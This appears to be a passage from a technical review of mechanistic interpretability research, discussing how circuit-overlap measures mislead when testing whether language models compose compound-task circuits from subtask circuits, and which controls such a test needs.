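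Splitting the task by the order of the names yielded good circuits without the three connections. But the split makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed using position alone. This makes the evidence against a shared core weaker than the evidence against a unique circuit.

For compound tasks, counting connections can therefore mislead even when the extraction is stable. A compound circuit could share only 5% of its connections with the union of the subtask circuits, and those few could still account for most of its performance.

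The training target also affects how similar the extracted circuits are. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison using Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask over connections. When they trained the mask only to get the answer right, the least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 0.06. When they trained it to match the model's full output distribution, the lowest IoU was 0.34. This may partly explain why Mondorf and colleagues, who matched the full distribution, got the same mask from five training runs. Sheng and Fu trained their masks on the correct tactic, which allows more alternative circuits.

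### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they compute. They gave five Pythia models the same copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare words to common ones, or from a mixture of them. The team extracted three circuits for each model and token condition, 75 in total.

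Circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average IoU of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

To test this, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band's circuit. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73 points on the other bands, so they helped with copying in general. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuits. In these models,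 activations were also interchangeable between bands. When the researchers copied them from a run on one band into a run on another, the output followed the source run at least 94% of the time.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the network had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and recall a memorised answer. In six networks where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components, the test detected the difference.

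Low overlap between the union of subtask circuits and the compound circuit is not enough to show that the compound task has a separate mechanism. A better baseline is the overlap between repeated extractions of the same circuit. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three extractions from the same band, yet the circuits performed equally well on one another's data. If two extractions of one compound circuit have an IoU of 0.4, we can't expect the union of its subtask circuits to match it much more closely, even if the network assembles the compound circuit entirely from them.

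Chen and colleagues used a penalty to force their two circuits apart, but no penalty was applied to the copying circuits. We don't yet know whether the two circuits for choosing a name also do the same computation. Exchanging activations between them, as in the copying experiment, would be a good way to find out.

### Connections or components?

Researchers can run an extracted circuit of connections in two ways. They can keep only the selected connections, or keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second option raised the measured accuracy of the common core of their largest model by 85 percentage points.

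Extracting circuits as sets of components or as sets of connections changes whether their union includes everything composition needs. Suppose f's circuit ends in head A and g's circuit begins with head B. The compound task needs a connection from A to B to carry the intermediate result. Neither primitive task needs this connection, so a union of connections omits it, and it counts as a bridge. A union of components includes both heads and therefore the connection between them.

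Wang and colleagues defined circuits for two-step arithmetic by their connections. The masks for string edits and logic proofs kept or removed whole activations, so they automatically included any link between two retained parts. The same network could therefore look like a union of subtask circuits plus a bridge in one study and an exact union in another, and bridge fractions from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

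### A core that every task uses

Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. None of these tasks is built from the others, so the overlap between their circuits shows how similar circuits are without composition.

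With attention heads and whole MLPs as components, the answer is very similar. In circuits made by keeping the top 10% of components for each example and then those that recurred in at least half of the examples, two tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. From the published circuit sizes, the shared core makes up about 35% of two tasks' combined components in Llama-3.2-3B and 76% in Gemma 2 2B. (The text of the paper gives somewhat higher shares.)

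Most of this core consists of MLPs. In Llama, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs, half of all the MLPs in the model. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to relevant parts of the prompt in every task. In Gemma, the top 10% of components for a typical example included at least 20 of the model's 26 MLPs, so circuits of that size could not differ much.

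Li and Subramani then ablated each task's circuit and measured the effect on all six tasks. Under EAP-IG, the attribution method that Wang and colleagues also used, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. When they removed the shared core and the exclusive parts separately, removing the core reduced performance the most on every task except addition.

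A shared core inflates agreement between any union and any compound circuit. A Llama circuit in this study has about 58 components and shares about 30 with another task's circuit, so a single circuit for another task would cover about 52% of it, and a union of two would cover more. In Gemma, a single circuit would cover about 86%. Coverage of 80% could therefore be meaningful in Llama but not in Gemma. For the same reason, a mismatched union is a better baseline than chance, and the overlap between Wang and colleagues' single-operation circuits casts doubt on their result.

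Using smaller components removes most of the shared core, but the resulting circuits vary widely between examples of the same task. Circuits of individual MLP neurons barely overlapped between tasks, except for the two sets of science questions, and removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. The neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, so a union of two such task circuits would miss most of the neurons the model uses on any particular problem.

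The extraction method can affect a circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and relevance patching, another attribution method, produced circuits for the same task with an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. If researchers used one method for the primitive tasks and another for the compound task, low overlap would be almost no evidence that the compound circuit isn't built from the primitive ones.

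### Mixing two tasks is not chaining them

High coverage can also arise without any composition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows this with datasets that mix two tasks in equal parts. In one mixture, half of the examples were additions and half were entity binding questions, which ask which object is in which box. No example combined the two tasks, and the researchers extracted a single circuit from the whole mixture.

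In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mixed circuit matched the addition circuit's faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, and its faithfulness of 0.70 on entity binding exceeded the entity-binding circuit's 0.60. The separate circuits failed on each other's tasks, with faithfulness of −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Across all the mixtures, models and methods the researchers tested, 88% to 99% of the mixed circuit's connections were in at least one of the separate circuits.

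By the usual measure, this is an almost exact union with a tiny bridge. But a simple property of averages explains most of it. A connection's score on an equal mixture is the mean of its scores on the two tasks, A and B:

$$s_{\text{mix}}(e) = \tfrac{1}{2}s_A(e) + \tfrac{1}{2}s_B(e), \qquad |s_{\text{mix}}(e)| \le \max\big(|s_A(e)|, |s_B(e)|\big)$$

Each of the three circuits keeps its top 5% of connections, so their cut-offs differ, and the mixed circuit includes a few connections that pass the cut-off for neither task. If all three used the same cut-off, every connection in the mixed circuit would have to pass it on at least one of the two tasks.

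A compound task has no such guarantee of high coverage, because the network has to do both steps on the same example. A connection that passes the intermediate result from one step to the other can score highly on the compound task and zero on both primitive tasks. Coverage of 95% would therefore be informative for a compound task, though not for a mixture.

A compound dataset can also be an unintended mixture. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model can take the stepwise route on some examples of a task and the direct route on others. A single circuit for the whole dataset would combine the two routes, and its coverage would depend on how common each route is. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes grouping examples by their attribution scores and extracting a circuit for each group. For a compound task, one could then compare each group's circuit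 with the union.

The primitive datasets need the same care. The researchers made variants of each task by changing features such as wording, length or the position of the relevant item, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In just 43 of the pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

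In a compound task g(f(x)), the second step, g, acts on the intermediate result f(x). If researchers extract g's circuit from inputs that differ from these intermediate results in length, format or position, it may miss the parts that handle f(x). For (61 − 45) × 45, they should therefore extract the multiplication circuit from problems like 16 × 45, not 3 × 4. Even then, the prompt for the primitive task contains the 16, while in the compound task the model has to compute it.

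These failures are consistent with the copying experiment, because changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps of the task, while moving the relevant object may require a different way of finding it. Testing each circuit on the other condition can show whether it transfers. Overlap is a poor substitute for this test, since the median IoU was 0.54 for pairs of variants that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one.

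### Ties and rankings

Some apparent agreement between circuits comes from how researchers rank attention heads. Sheng and Fu compared the heads that their dense and 75%-sparse models used for logic proofs. They ranked each model's heads by the number of circuit connections through them and compared the top ten. On proofs that both models solved, the average IoU was 0.666, which is about what two lists of ten have when they share eight heads.

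However, many heads had equal counts, and the program ordered tied heads by their position in the model. Because it did this for both lists, they overlapped even where the scores did not distinguish between heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the IoU fell to 0.028, or about half a head in common.

This comparison was between two models on the same tasks, but the same problem could arise when researchers compare the top of a union's ranking with the top of a compound circuit's. The risk is greatest for counts and for masks with many values at exactly zero or one, because these produce many ties, and lower for gradient-based scores, which rarely tie.

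Circuit size also depends on the extraction method. With the method that produced the most compact circuits, Sheng and Fu found smaller circuits in the curriculum models than in those first trained only on atomic or only on compound proofs. When they instead kept the fewest components needed to stay within a set loss, the curriculum models had the largest circuits at the strictest limit, but not at looser ones. They calculated bridge fractions only for the compact circuits, so we don't know whether the link between large bridges and better composition would hold with another method.

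### Controls for a test of composition

A convincing test would begin by extracting each of the three circuits several times, with fresh examples each time but the same method, ablation values and training target. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that it takes two to five extractions per condition to detect the small differences in overlap they found. The union should contain the components that recur in most extractions of each primitive circuit, and the agreement between repeated extractions of the compound circuit shows the most overlap to expect. This agreement should also be compared with chance, because repeated extractions from Sheng and Fu's sparse model had an IoU of about 0.8 when the researchers compared groups of connections, but random choices from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77.

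Random unions should match the real union in total size, number of components of each type, and how those components are spread over the layers. Matching only total size would make the test too easy for circuits with many MLPs, because a random set would consist mostly of attention heads. Researchers should run each union, real or random, alone on the compound task and score it by exact match.

Mismatched unions control for the shared core and are most informative when only one step is wrong. For the task of naming the capital of a person's country of birth, one could keep the circuit for capitals and replace the circuit for countries of birth with an equally large one for professions. If coverage and accuracy hardly change, there is no evidence that the model reuses the first step. Replacing the circuit for capitals instead would test the second step.

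Selective ablation should then target the components that the compound circuit shares with f's circuit but not with g's or the mismatched ones. If the compound task reuses f's circuit, removing these components should damage both f and the compound task, leave g and the unrelated tasks largely intact, and do more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type. Components this specific to one task can exist even at the level of whole heads and MLPs. In Li and Subramani's experiment, removing the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. Sheng and Fu ran the complementary test by removing the bridge. A model with two routes to f(x) may still compute it after losing one, so intact performance on the compound task is evidence against reuse only if the same removal damages f.
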